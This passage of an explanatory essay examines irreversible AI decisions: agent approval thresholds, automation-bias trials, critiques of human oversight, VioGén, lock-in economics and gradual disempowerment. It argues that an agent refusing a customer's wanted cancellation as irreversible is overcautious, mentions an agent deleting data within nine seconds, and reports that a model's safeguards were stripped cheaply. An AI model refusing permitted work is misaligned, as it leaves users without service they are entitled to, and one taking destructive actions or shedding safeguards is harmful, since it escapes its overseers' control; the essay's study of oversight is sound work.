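If the steps score 1, 0.9 and 0.7, the result is 0.7. The program refuses anything below 0.8, so it would block this action.

Kang and colleagues tested six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The program improved average task results in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. It helped four of the weaker models with airline tasks, but the score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop's tasks. The test measured completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so it can't show whether the program prevented enough harm to justify the tasks left uncompleted. A customer who asks a shop to cancel an order usually wants the cancellation to be final, so an agent that refuses because it is irreversible doesn't protect the customer. The system should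 ask the customer instead of refusing.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve requests to keep an agent working stop paying close attention to them. The user must finish the task while judging each step as an expert, often with little information about the agent's plan. Automation bias makes this harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends reserving requests for consequential actions so that they remain meaningful. It treats the right number of requests as an unsolved research question, since too many lead to mechanical approval, and with too few, a request may come only after an irreversible step.

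Users of Anthropic's coding agent supervise it differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic, which sells such agents, concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety.

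That objection is reasonable against requiring approval for every action, but it is weaker against requiring it only for irreversible ones, which would cover about one call in 125 by Anthropic's figure. Interrupting an agent is also a poor substitute for approval when the action is fast. Someone watching the PocketOS agent would have had nine seconds to notice the deletion, understand it and stop it.

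## Whether human review prevents irreversible errors

An approval step prevents a loss only if the reviewer refuses the request when the system is wrong. In the earlier example of an agency that couldn't get its case officers back, a reviewer had to be right about 71% of the time for the approval step to be worthwhile. Whether real reviewers do that well depends largely on the conditions they work under.

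To prevent an irreversible error, a reviewer needs time to examine the case before the decision takes effect, and information that the system lacked or misread. The reviewer must also be able to recognise a mistake, have the authority to stop the action, and be willing to disagree with the system. One condition can't make up for the lack of another. For example, a nurse who can only add a comment to the file can't stop a refusal of treatment, even if the nurse sees that it is wrong.

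Officers' willingness to overrule the system depends partly on their employer. An officer with 60 files to close in a day falls behind by spending an hour on one of them. An officer who wrongly overrules the system is also held responsible for the mistake, whereas few managers would blame someone for following a wrong recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding a system should not harm a person's career where managers measure how many cases people process.

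Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight, described a related danger on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, using Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone". A frontline worker in the loop may absorb the blame for a faulty system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

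### Green's critique of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, including the GDPR and Canada's directive. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Few cited evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies rely on, and most of the research Green reviewed suggested that people can't.

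Some human reviewers trusted automated systems too much. Police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. Reviewers also made poor decisions to overrule a system. American judges often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. An override can therefore cause irreversible harm too, because a defendant cannot get back time spent in jail.

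Green's other objection was that a human oversight requirement makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Officials feel safe adopting it, and vendors and agencies can shift the blame for its errors to the staff who use it. Laux adds that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If that human is ineffective, the requirement increases trust without reducing the danger.

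Green mentioned an exception in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening algorithm's errors. Later research helps explain why reviewers sometimes succeed and has begun to test ways to help them do better.

### Doctors with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. The other half saw recommendations without errors.

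According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the AI. Those given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases where the advice was unaltered, they were right in about 62% of the cases where it was altered. Many therefore avoided the errors, but the training had not made them reliable reviewers. The comparison group had correct AI advice rather than none, so the trial can't show whether doctors would have done better without the AI.

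*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did worse. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build their trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
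|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the best group missed more than half of the cases in which they most needed to disagree with the system. The system was fictitious and the researchers had built up the readers' trust in it, so these rates may not apply to a real clinic. A real tool may make fewer mistakes, but reviewers could then be less alert to them.

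Small obstacles can discourage people from correcting an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. An approval screen on which "yes" takes one click and "no" requires a written explanation would create the same problem. If an organisation wants written reasons, it should ask for them for approvals as well as rejections.

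Automation bias varies between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy. Cadets differ from the public in many ways, so the gap doesn't prove that training reduces the bias. The experiment also measured only errors in which people followed bad advice. People may also fail to act because a system gives no warning, which matters when a wrongly low risk score leaves someone without protection.

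### Social workers who knew more than the algorithm

The best evidence that people can improve on an algorithm comes from *Better Together?*, in which Grimon and Mills (2025) studied social workers in a large Colorado county. The workers meet in teams of about five to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and they send an investigator in roughly 30% of cases. A wrong decision not to investigate can leave a child with an abuser.

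An algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Over 17 months, the researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children to have their scores either shown to the teams or hidden from them. The teams were free to ignore the scores, but consulted them in at least 73% of the decisions where scores were available.

Children in the group with visible scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm also fell by 0.05 standard deviations, although that result was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated more of the children who were at risk of harm and fewer of those who were not, without investigating more families overall. They didn't simply follow the scores.

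The workers had a good reason to disagree with the algorithm, because it relied mainly on the family's history with the child protection service and didn't use the new allegation. A child with no history could have a low score even if a teacher had just reported clear signs of sexual abuse. The teams also heard the whole allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score, and their decision had to be unanimous. Before the trial, managers had trained them with examples in which following the score alone would have been a mistake.

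This trial compared workers who had an algorithm with workers who didn't. Legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They concluded that the workers with the algorithm probably did better than the algorithm would have alone. That estimate is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, but it bears more directly on human review.

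Cardiologists also benefited from AI that they could check. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 patients with suspected genetic heart disease. Each case went to one cardiologist with AI assistance and one without. Specialists who didn't know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted ones and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. The cardiologists could compare the AI's statements with the original scans and test data, and they noticed invented or mistaken statements in eight cases. The trial tested AI assistance rather than human review of an AI's decision, and it doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the cardiologists overlooked.

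Consistent with these results, Vaccaro and colleagues combined more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. According to the summary in *Humanwashing* (2026), working together reduced accuracy where the AI was better than the people and increased it where the AI was not. This supports the earlier point that a reviewer has to contribute something the system lacks. It makes Green's conclusion more specific, but it also means that review may become harder to justify as systems improve.

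*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on oversight consists mainly of theory and controlled studies with artificial tasks. A reviewer's performance in a 75-minute test may poorly predict how well the same person reviews decisions after six months on the job approving almost everything.

### What a review is worth

An organisation can use a simple test to decide whether to pay for review. Reviewing a case is worthwhile if

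error rate × catch rate × unrecoverable loss > cost of review.

The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer stops. Suppose a system makes an error in 2% of cases, and each error causes an unrecoverable loss of $50,000. If reviewers catch 30% of the errors, a review is worth up to 0.02 × 0.30 × $50,000 = $300 per case. If they catch only 5%, a review is worth up to $50 per case.

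| Catch rate | Errors caught in 1,000 cases | Errors missed | Value of review per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 19 | $50 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 | $200 |
| 30% | 6 | 14 | $300 |
| 45% | 9 | 11 | $450 |

The rates of 20% and 45% are close to those of the least and most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. Even at the higher rate, reviewers miss more than half of the errors, so a review can be well worth doing and still fail to prevent most of the loss.

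Passing the test means only that a review is better than none. Suppose a quick glance at each file costs $10 and catches 5% of the errors, while a proper investigation costs $120 and catches 30%. Both pass, but the glance has a net gain of $40 per case and the investigation $180. An organisation that considered the glance first and adopted it because it passed would give up $140 per case.

The calculation should count only the unrecoverable part of the loss. If the organisation could restore $40,000 of the $50,000 after a complaint, prior review that catches 30% of errors would be worth just $60 per case. Handling complaints might then cost less than review, provided that the people affected notice the errors and complain.

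The test also leaves out correct decisions that reviewers wrongly block. If reviewers block 1% of correct decisions and each such mistake costs $10,000, the loss is 0.98 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $98 per case. Review with a 30% catch rate is then worth $202 per case instead of $300. At a 5% catch rate it loses $48 per case, so the organisation would do better without review even if the reviewers were unpaid.

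The catch rate is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. An organisation may know what a review costs and roughly how large the loss could be, but it can't observe the errors its reviewers miss.

### Spain's police risk scores

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers enter information from interviews and records, and the system assigns a risk level, which guides how much protection she receives, from basic monitoring to intensive surveillance. The risk level is officially a recommendation, and officers may change it.

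Spanish police rarely override Viogén's risk score. Spanish officials said that the police accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas' summary of an outside audit, gives the same figure. It adds that only 35% of women know their own score, which makes it hard for the others to point out a mistake.

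If the system were wrong in 5% of cases and officers changed exactly those scores, they would still accept 95%, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that they are failing. But the Interior Ministry's own figures suggest that serious errors remain. About 8% of the women whom the system rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, have reported further harm. At least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after an assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, The New York Times found that the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

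These deaths don't measure how often officers catch the system's errors either. If most women receive low scores, many of those killed will have had low scores even if the system ranks risk fairly well. To judge the review, the ministry would have to compare outcomes for similar women whose scores officers did and did not change.

In *AI that suggests solutions*, Sanz Gallardo (2026) argues that human oversight of VioGén has become a formality. Officers treat the risk level as a starting point and interpret the rest of the case in light of it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. They are also short of time, and because the level comes with a standard set of police measures, an officer who disagrees with it has to depart from the usual routine too.

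In 2025 the ministry removed the system's "no risk" category, required officers to record more about the circumstances of each case, and introduced personal protection plans. The extra information could give officers better grounds for disagreeing with the score, if they have time to use it.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether people really make the decisions. In the United States, patients are suing the health insurer UnitedHealth over an AI program called nH Predict. The insurer's documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The patients allege in the *Joint Status Report* (2025) that the company forces its nurses and physicians to follow the program's output exactly. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

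The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate report that found the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the program. The increase doesn't show whether employees or the program made the decisions. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of employees were involved in issuing these denials, which could be true in either case. The court ordered the company to hand over documents on how it reviewed the program and on staff performance and pay. The case was still open in August, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Notice of Hearing on Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026).

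### Improving review or relying on it less

One way to improve human review is for reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the system's output, so that the output can't anchor them. The Colorado teams did something similar by hearing the allegation before the score. But a reviewer who forms an independent view has to do most of the work that the system was supposed to save.

An organisation can also insert cases with known errors among the real ones and count how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 30 out of 100, the true catch rate is probably between about 21% and 40%, which is precise enough for the test above. The software must block these cases even if a reviewer approves them, or the exercise could cause the loss it was meant to prevent. Repeating the exercise would show whether reviewers are losing skill.

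Laux prefers this kind of evidence to a checklist. An employer can give an overseer two sheets of instructions and record that the overseer has been trained, but only a test shows whether the overseer can apply them. He accepts that such testing is slow and expensive.

Overrides deserve monitoring too, but counting them is of little use without tracking their results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. They overrode it far more often than Spanish police override VioGén, but frequent overrides don't necessarily mean that the review is good. The same article cites a study in which only some judges did better than the algorithm. An organisation that tracks results could give difficult cases to the people whose overrides turn out well.

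Warnings on the screen can help as well. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Some of the doctors also saw the AI's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light that combined three AI models' ratings of each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. But the light is useful only when the models detect the error. If all three make the same mistake, wrong advice could get a green light.

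The other response is to rely less on reviewers. Green proposed that an agency should justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without democratic approval.

Some financial regulators have also begun to doubt the value of a person in the loop. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought keeping overall accountability was more important than having a person in the loop. This accountability makes it harder for senior managers to blame a clerk who had 30 seconds to approve a loan decision, and gives those managers a reason to pay for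 better systems.

But accountability is less effective when harm is irreversible, because penalties come after the loss. In September 2020 Spain's Audiencia Nacional, a national court, ordered the Interior Ministry to pay compensation over a mistaken VioGén assessment. Such a judgment may make the ministry more careful, but it can't undo the harm.

Limits on use don't have this weakness, because they apply before the first case. An organisation could let a system grant benefits but not stop them, or raise a woman's risk level but not lower it. In the example with a 5% catch rate, reviewers miss 19 errors in every 1,000 cases, which costs $950,000. An organisation that can't raise the catch rate should decide before launch whether the system is worth that loss. If it isn't, the organisation should limit the system to decisions that people can still correct.

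## How reversible decisions add up to lasting social change

An agency that lets its AI system make only reversible decisions can still become unable to do without the system. Lasting change sometimes results from many acts that people could have reversed one by one, rather than from a single irreversible act.

A developer who publishes a model's weights makes a single choice that it can't take back. The weights are the numbers set in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. The developer can close the download page, but people who already have copies can keep them and remove the safeguards. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing one Chinese model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese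 AI, House Says* (2026), the model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

Requiring human oversight of irreversible decisions works well for publishing a model's weights, because publication happens on a particular date and a person can refuse before then. Dependence on AI grows gradually, with no such date. For example, a ministry buys a drafting tool and later leaves a vacancy open because the tool does the work. It could cancel the licence or fill the post within months, and so could every other ministry. But after ten years of such choices, the ministries may all be unable to work without AI.

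### Arthur's adoption model

Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events. It can lead to lock-in, a state that persists because leaving it has become too costly, even if a better one exists. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed how this can happen when everyone chooses sensibly. He studied two technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them, which may happen because manufacturers learn from experience or because users benefit from compatibility. *Path Dependence*, a survey of the subject, gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway if more connecting lines use it.

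In the model, people arrive one at a time and choose technology A or B. On average, half are type R and naturally prefer A, while the others are type S and prefer B. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers who have already adopted A and B, and suppose the benefits are as follows.

| Person choosing | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + *a* | 7 + *b* |
| Type S | 7 + *a* | 10 + *b* |

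A type R person chooses B if 7 + *b* is greater than 10 + *a*, that is, when B leads by more than 3 adopters. Suppose A has 5 adopters and B has 9. The next type R person would get 15 from A and 16 from B, and so chooses B despite preferring A. Type S people choose B anyway, so B's lead grows with every arrival and nobody chooses A again.

At a lead of exactly three, type R people are indifferent. If they choose at random, as in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, one technology gets four ahead after an average of only 12 adopters. Each technology is equally likely to win, and the winner depends on who happens to arrive early.

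The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose each new adopter adds 2 to the value of A but only 1 to the value of B. If the first four people are all type S and choose B, the next type R person gets 10 from A and 11 from B, so B still locks in. After 1,000 people have adopted B, a type R person gets 1,007 from it. If those 1,000 people had adopted A instead, the same person would get 2,010.

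The cost of reversing the outcome rises with each adoption. In the original example, if B leads by *L*, a government must offer a subsidy of more than *L* − 3 to get the next type R person to choose A, or more than *L* + 3 for a type S person. At a lead of 4, a subsidy just above 1 would persuade the type R person, but at a lead of 100 it would take more than 97. Arthur (1983) warned in an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that subsidies for the losing technology are hard to get right, because a small one has no effect and a large one may drive out the technology that was winning.

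Arthur assumed that each person's choice of technology is permanent, but lock-in doesn't depend on that assumption. If people could switch at no cost, the type R people who had chosen A early on would move to B once B's lead passed 3, and the lead would grow faster. Anyone could go back to A, but would be worse off there alone. They might all gain by moving back together, as they would if A improved faster, but nobody would gain by going first.

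### Whether lock-in is a mistake

The best-known critics of this theory are Liebowitz and Margolis. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they point out that an early choice may last without doing harm, like a habit of parting one's hair on the left, or may turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. They see a market failure only where people did not take a better alternative that was both known and feasible. They think such cases are hard to find, because people who are losing out have a reason to look for a better arrangement. They also dispute the theory's standard examples, the QWERTY keyboard and the victory of VHS over Betamax video recorders.

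Their objection is a good reason not to treat every lasting technology as an error. But a rule about irreversibility has a different purpose from a theory of market failure. The option argument for caution applies when people choose reasonably but may later learn something they can no longer act on. The people who lose out must also be able to change the arrangement, and a claimant who suffers because an agency has no case officers left can't hire any.

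Arthur accepted that lock-in isn't inevitable. If the benefits of a larger user base level off, two technologies can share the market. This may happen with AI models, since Fortune (2026) reported in July that companies were experimenting with different models for different tasks rather than switching entirely to Chinese ones. But having several suppliers doesn't prevent dependence on AI in general, because a company that can switch models in a week may still be unable to go back to doing the work with people.

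### Rare errors and copies of one model

Small risks can also add up in a way that has nothing to do with path dependence. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, consider a large number of AI actions, each with a small chance of contributing to an irreversible loss. If that chance is *p* and the system takes *N* actions, the chance that none of them causes a loss is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one loss is therefore

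1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With a *p* of 1 in 100,000 and 100,000 actions, the chance of at least one loss is about 63%. An organisation could test each type of action thoroughly, find almost no errors, and still be more likely than not to suffer a loss. If human reviewers catch 30% of the errors before they do any harm, the chance is still about 50%.

The formula holds only if errors are independent, as Shu and Wei state. Copies of the same model don't make independent errors, because they have the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. An input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. For example, the admissions system that misread German grades rejected all 40 deserving applicants with those grades, rather than a random few.

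The table compares three cases with 100,000 actions. The average number of errors is 1 in each case.

| How errors occur | Chance of any error | Number of errors if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | Usually 1 or 2 |
| In groups of 1,000 that always fail together | 0.1% | Almost always 1,000 |
| All together | 0.001% | 100,000 |

For copies of one model, the formula overstates the chance that something will go wrong and understates the chance of a very large failure. This matters for reversibility because people can often repair one error but not 100,000 at once. For example, a city can find a flat for one family that lost its home because its benefit was wrongly stopped, but not for 100,000 such families.

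In principle, a trigger attached to individual actions can still help with these errors, because an identifiable action causes each loss. In Arthur's model there is no such action, and the market locks in even though everyone makes the right choice for themselves.

### Loss of skill

People may lose the ability to do work they have handed to a machine. The most discussed evidence is from a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool for detecting polyps. The doctors then did some colonoscopies with the tool and some without it.

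The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, and exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

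The study was observational, so something other than the tool may explain the fall. The patients before and after were different people. The doctors were also busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period compared with 795 in the first, and tired doctors may miss more. Even with the tool's help, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, lower than their unaided rate before it arrived. That difference could be due to chance, but if the tool worked well and the only change was that doctors had lost skill without it, one would expect the aided rate to be higher.

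Three months is also a short time for a doctor to lose skills built up over decades. The doctors may instead have paid less attention once they were used to the tool highlighting polyps. If so, they might recover within a week of working without it. The study didn't test this, so it is evidence that performance can fall, but not that the fall is hard to reverse.

Doctors who train with the tool from the start may be at greater risk, because they would need a teacher to learn skills that experienced doctors who have lost them can practise again. If hospitals use AI for long enough, the last doctors who could teach the unaided method will retire.

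### Loss of staff and records

An organisation can lose its human fallback for an AI system without dismissing anyone. Suppose an agency starts with 100 case officers and 15% of those remaining leave each year. It doesn't replace them because an AI system covers their work. After five years, 44 officers remain, and after ten years, 20. If every officer, including those newly trained, can train one newcomer a year and nobody else leaves, the agency can get back to 100 officers in two years from 44, or three years from 20. Once the last officer has left, it must find teachers elsewhere.

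This calculation assumes that the remaining officers still know how to decide claims. If they have spent ten years approving the system's recommendations, they may not. The agency should also expect to pay for more than their salaries, since it will need the old forms, office space and procedures.

Records can also deteriorate in the same period. An officer who decides a claim may note that the claimant's landlord confirmed the rent by telephone, while an automated file may contain only a score. After several years, the agency may have few recent human decisions for newcomers to learn from. It will also have less to compare the system with, so it may struggle to tell whether returning to human decisions would be an improvement.

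Every decision the managers made in this example was reversible. Each year the agency left some posts unfilled, and it could have advertised them the following week.

### Dependence on suppliers

The House report of 20 November 2026 concerns American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The chairmen of the two committees, who wrote the report, compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

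The chairmen wrote that removing deeply embedded foreign technology takes years and costs taxpayers billions of dollars. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported this as a warning that removing the AI models would take several years. But the foreword to the report gives a timescale of years for technologies such as Huawei's equipment and months for AI models.

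According to Bot Mutiny, the food delivery company DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families in more than a trivial way. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that the company behind the coding tool Cursor told the committees it was considering moving away from Chinese models. For a single company, this kind of dependence appears reversible with moderate effort.

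Removal from a whole economy could take much longer. If 1,000 companies each need six months, they will finish in six months if they can all work at once, but they will need five years if they all rely on the same specialists, who can help only 100 companies at a time. Some companies also may not know what they have to replace, because developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. Cursor's developer built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it. The chairmen's longer period could therefore be right for the whole economy, but DoorDash's estimate doesn't establish it.

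Adoption may also strengthen the suppliers. The News reported that a US congressional advisory body saw a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage" in China's open-source AI, partly because widespread use in industry generates data that improves the models. In Arthur's model, too, each adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model placed tenth in the most recent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. A company that stops using Chinese models may therefore have to accept a worse product or pay more for a closed one.

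But open weights can also make customers less dependent. In a letter to DoorDash in July, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee accepted that open-weight models offer an alternative to relying on a few proprietary providers. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can raise the price or withdraw the model, whereas a downloaded copy keeps working. The developer's irreversible decision to publish the weights therefore helps keep its customers' decisions reversible. That protection weakens as the copy falls behind newer models. The chairmen say that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

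### Changed expectations

People may act on a change before it happens and so help bring it about. Arthur found that rational expectations about which technology others will choose can make lock-in more likely. Career choices can have a similar effect. A student who expects AI to process all benefit claims has little reason to train as a case officer. If the benefits agency later advertises for officers and finds no qualified applicants, it has good reason to buy the AI system the student expected.

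The public's standards can change as well. Claimants who are used to getting an answer within an hour may see a return to three weeks as a failure, even if human officers made fewer mistakes. A minister who wanted to bring the officers back would then have to defend a slower service as well as a larger budget. Reversing the change would be politically harder than before, even though it would cost no more.

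Some of these changes are improvements that people may not want to reverse. Few patients would want a hospital to keep a less accurate method just so it could switch back. The problem arises when people later discover a serious fault and no longer have the skills, staff or habits they need for the alternative.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

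They begin by claiming that these institutions serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. People also influence them without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

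If AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A union has less power if the employer can replace its members with software. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or keep their consent. The paper compares such governments with oil-funded states, which depend less on taxing their people. Where companies or governments already gain from harming people, AI may also help them do so more effectively.

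The loss of influence can then spread from one area to another. A company that grows rich from automation can lobby for laws that allow more of it and pay for advertising that makes it seem normal. Attempts to help may have a similar effect. If a state supports everyone who has lost their wages to AI, those people depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people might eventually be unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, and might even struggle to survive.

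They describe the loss as "effectively irreversible", but for a different reason from Arthur's. In his model, going back becomes harder with each adoption. They argue that people also lose the means to reverse the change, because it weakens the wages, votes and strikes they would need to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that new technology has usually made people better off by distinguishing AI from earlier machines. Those machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move into other work. AI may eventually compete with people in nearly all cognitive work, leaving them fewer jobs to move into. They also acknowledge that people could stay rich for a time, by owning shares or receiving state payments, while losing control over what the economy produces.

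The paper argues that competition could keep people from stopping the danger even if they notice it. A company that insists on careful human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. This argument is stronger for companies than for governments. A government can bind every company in its territory at once, as many did when they banned child labour, so that no company loses by going first. Rival countries are harder to restrain because they have no common government.

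Another objection is that institutions check one another, so a government could restrain companies even if the market no longer served people. Kulveit and colleagues answer that influence between institutions can just as easily do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. History contains examples of both restraint and harmful influence, so neither argument settles what would happen with AI.

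Well-designed AI might also give people better advice and help them defend their interests, but the paper answers that society as a whole can drift away from what people want even when each system does what its user asks. A company's AI may follow its instructions perfectly by cutting jobs, and a minister's AI may follow its own by finding ways to govern with less public consent. Good advice would still help people see the problem, but they would need enough power to act on it.

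The argument depends most on the claim that institutions stop serving people they don't need. Some evidence counts against a strong version of this claim. Democracies pay pensions to people who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote, and Norway remains a democracy despite its large oil revenues. Defenders of the argument could reply that pensioners live among working relatives, and that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. The second reply would make Norway an example of path dependence. It suggests that a country may do better if it protects its citizens' political power before it automates most work than if it tries to restore that power afterwards.

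Kulveit and colleagues identify a way people could lose control, but don't estimate how likely it is or how long it would take. Their argument also depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people in most of the roles that now give them influence. The losses of skill and staff described above could happen long before that, and with much less capable systems.

### Why a careful reviewer would approve each step

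In the original version of Arthur's example, suppose A has 5 adopters and B has 8. A type S official is about to adopt B, which would increase its lead to 4 and lock in the market. To recognise this step as irreversible, a reviewer would need to know how many others had adopted each technology and how later adopters would choose. Even a reviewer who knew this would have good reason to approve, because B is worth 18 to the official's office and A only 12, and the next few adopters could lock in B even if the reviewer refused.

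Better reviewers wouldn't solve this problem. Automation bias and lack of time explain why people approve a wrong decision, but here the decision is right for the organisation that makes it, and any damage falls on society as a whole.

Requiring a human decision also changes nothing if people already make the decisions. Managers choose to buy AI systems and leave posts unfilled, and students choose their own careers. Each of these choices would satisfy UNESCO's rule, because a person made the final determination.

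Shu and Wei propose stricter limits. They would give AI no authority over irreversible decisions and no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or energy systems. They would also require outside approval before an AI system could expand its own powers beyond a small, fixed limit. This last condition addresses gradual change only where the system is increasing its own authority, so it wouldn't apply if a thousand managers each gave a system slightly more work.

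A decision can be reversible only because other people haven't made the same one yet. Suppose 200 benefits offices replace their case officers with the same AI system, one office at a time. Each manager has to state whether the office could go back, and each says it could, by hiring officers from neighbouring offices within six months. This is true for the first office, but by the time the last one switches, the neighbouring offices have no officers left.

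## Why irreversible social change is hard to recognise

The benefits offices lost the ability to go back to human case officers at some point between the first office switching and the two-hundredth, but no single office's records would show when. Someone studying all 200 offices would also struggle to tell, because judging whether a social change is irreversible requires answering four separate questions.

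| Question | Useful evidence | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Has something changed? | A long series of comparable measurements, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise | Treating the end of an unusual boom as a decline |
| Did AI cause it? | Similar people or firms with and without AI, and the order of events | Blaming AI for another change that reached the same people at the same time |
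| Would it persist if the cause went away? | Places where the cause has gone away | Calling a change permanent while its cause is still present |
| Could people reverse it at acceptable cost? | Attempts to reverse it, with their costs and results | Assuming that nobody could reverse it because nobody has |

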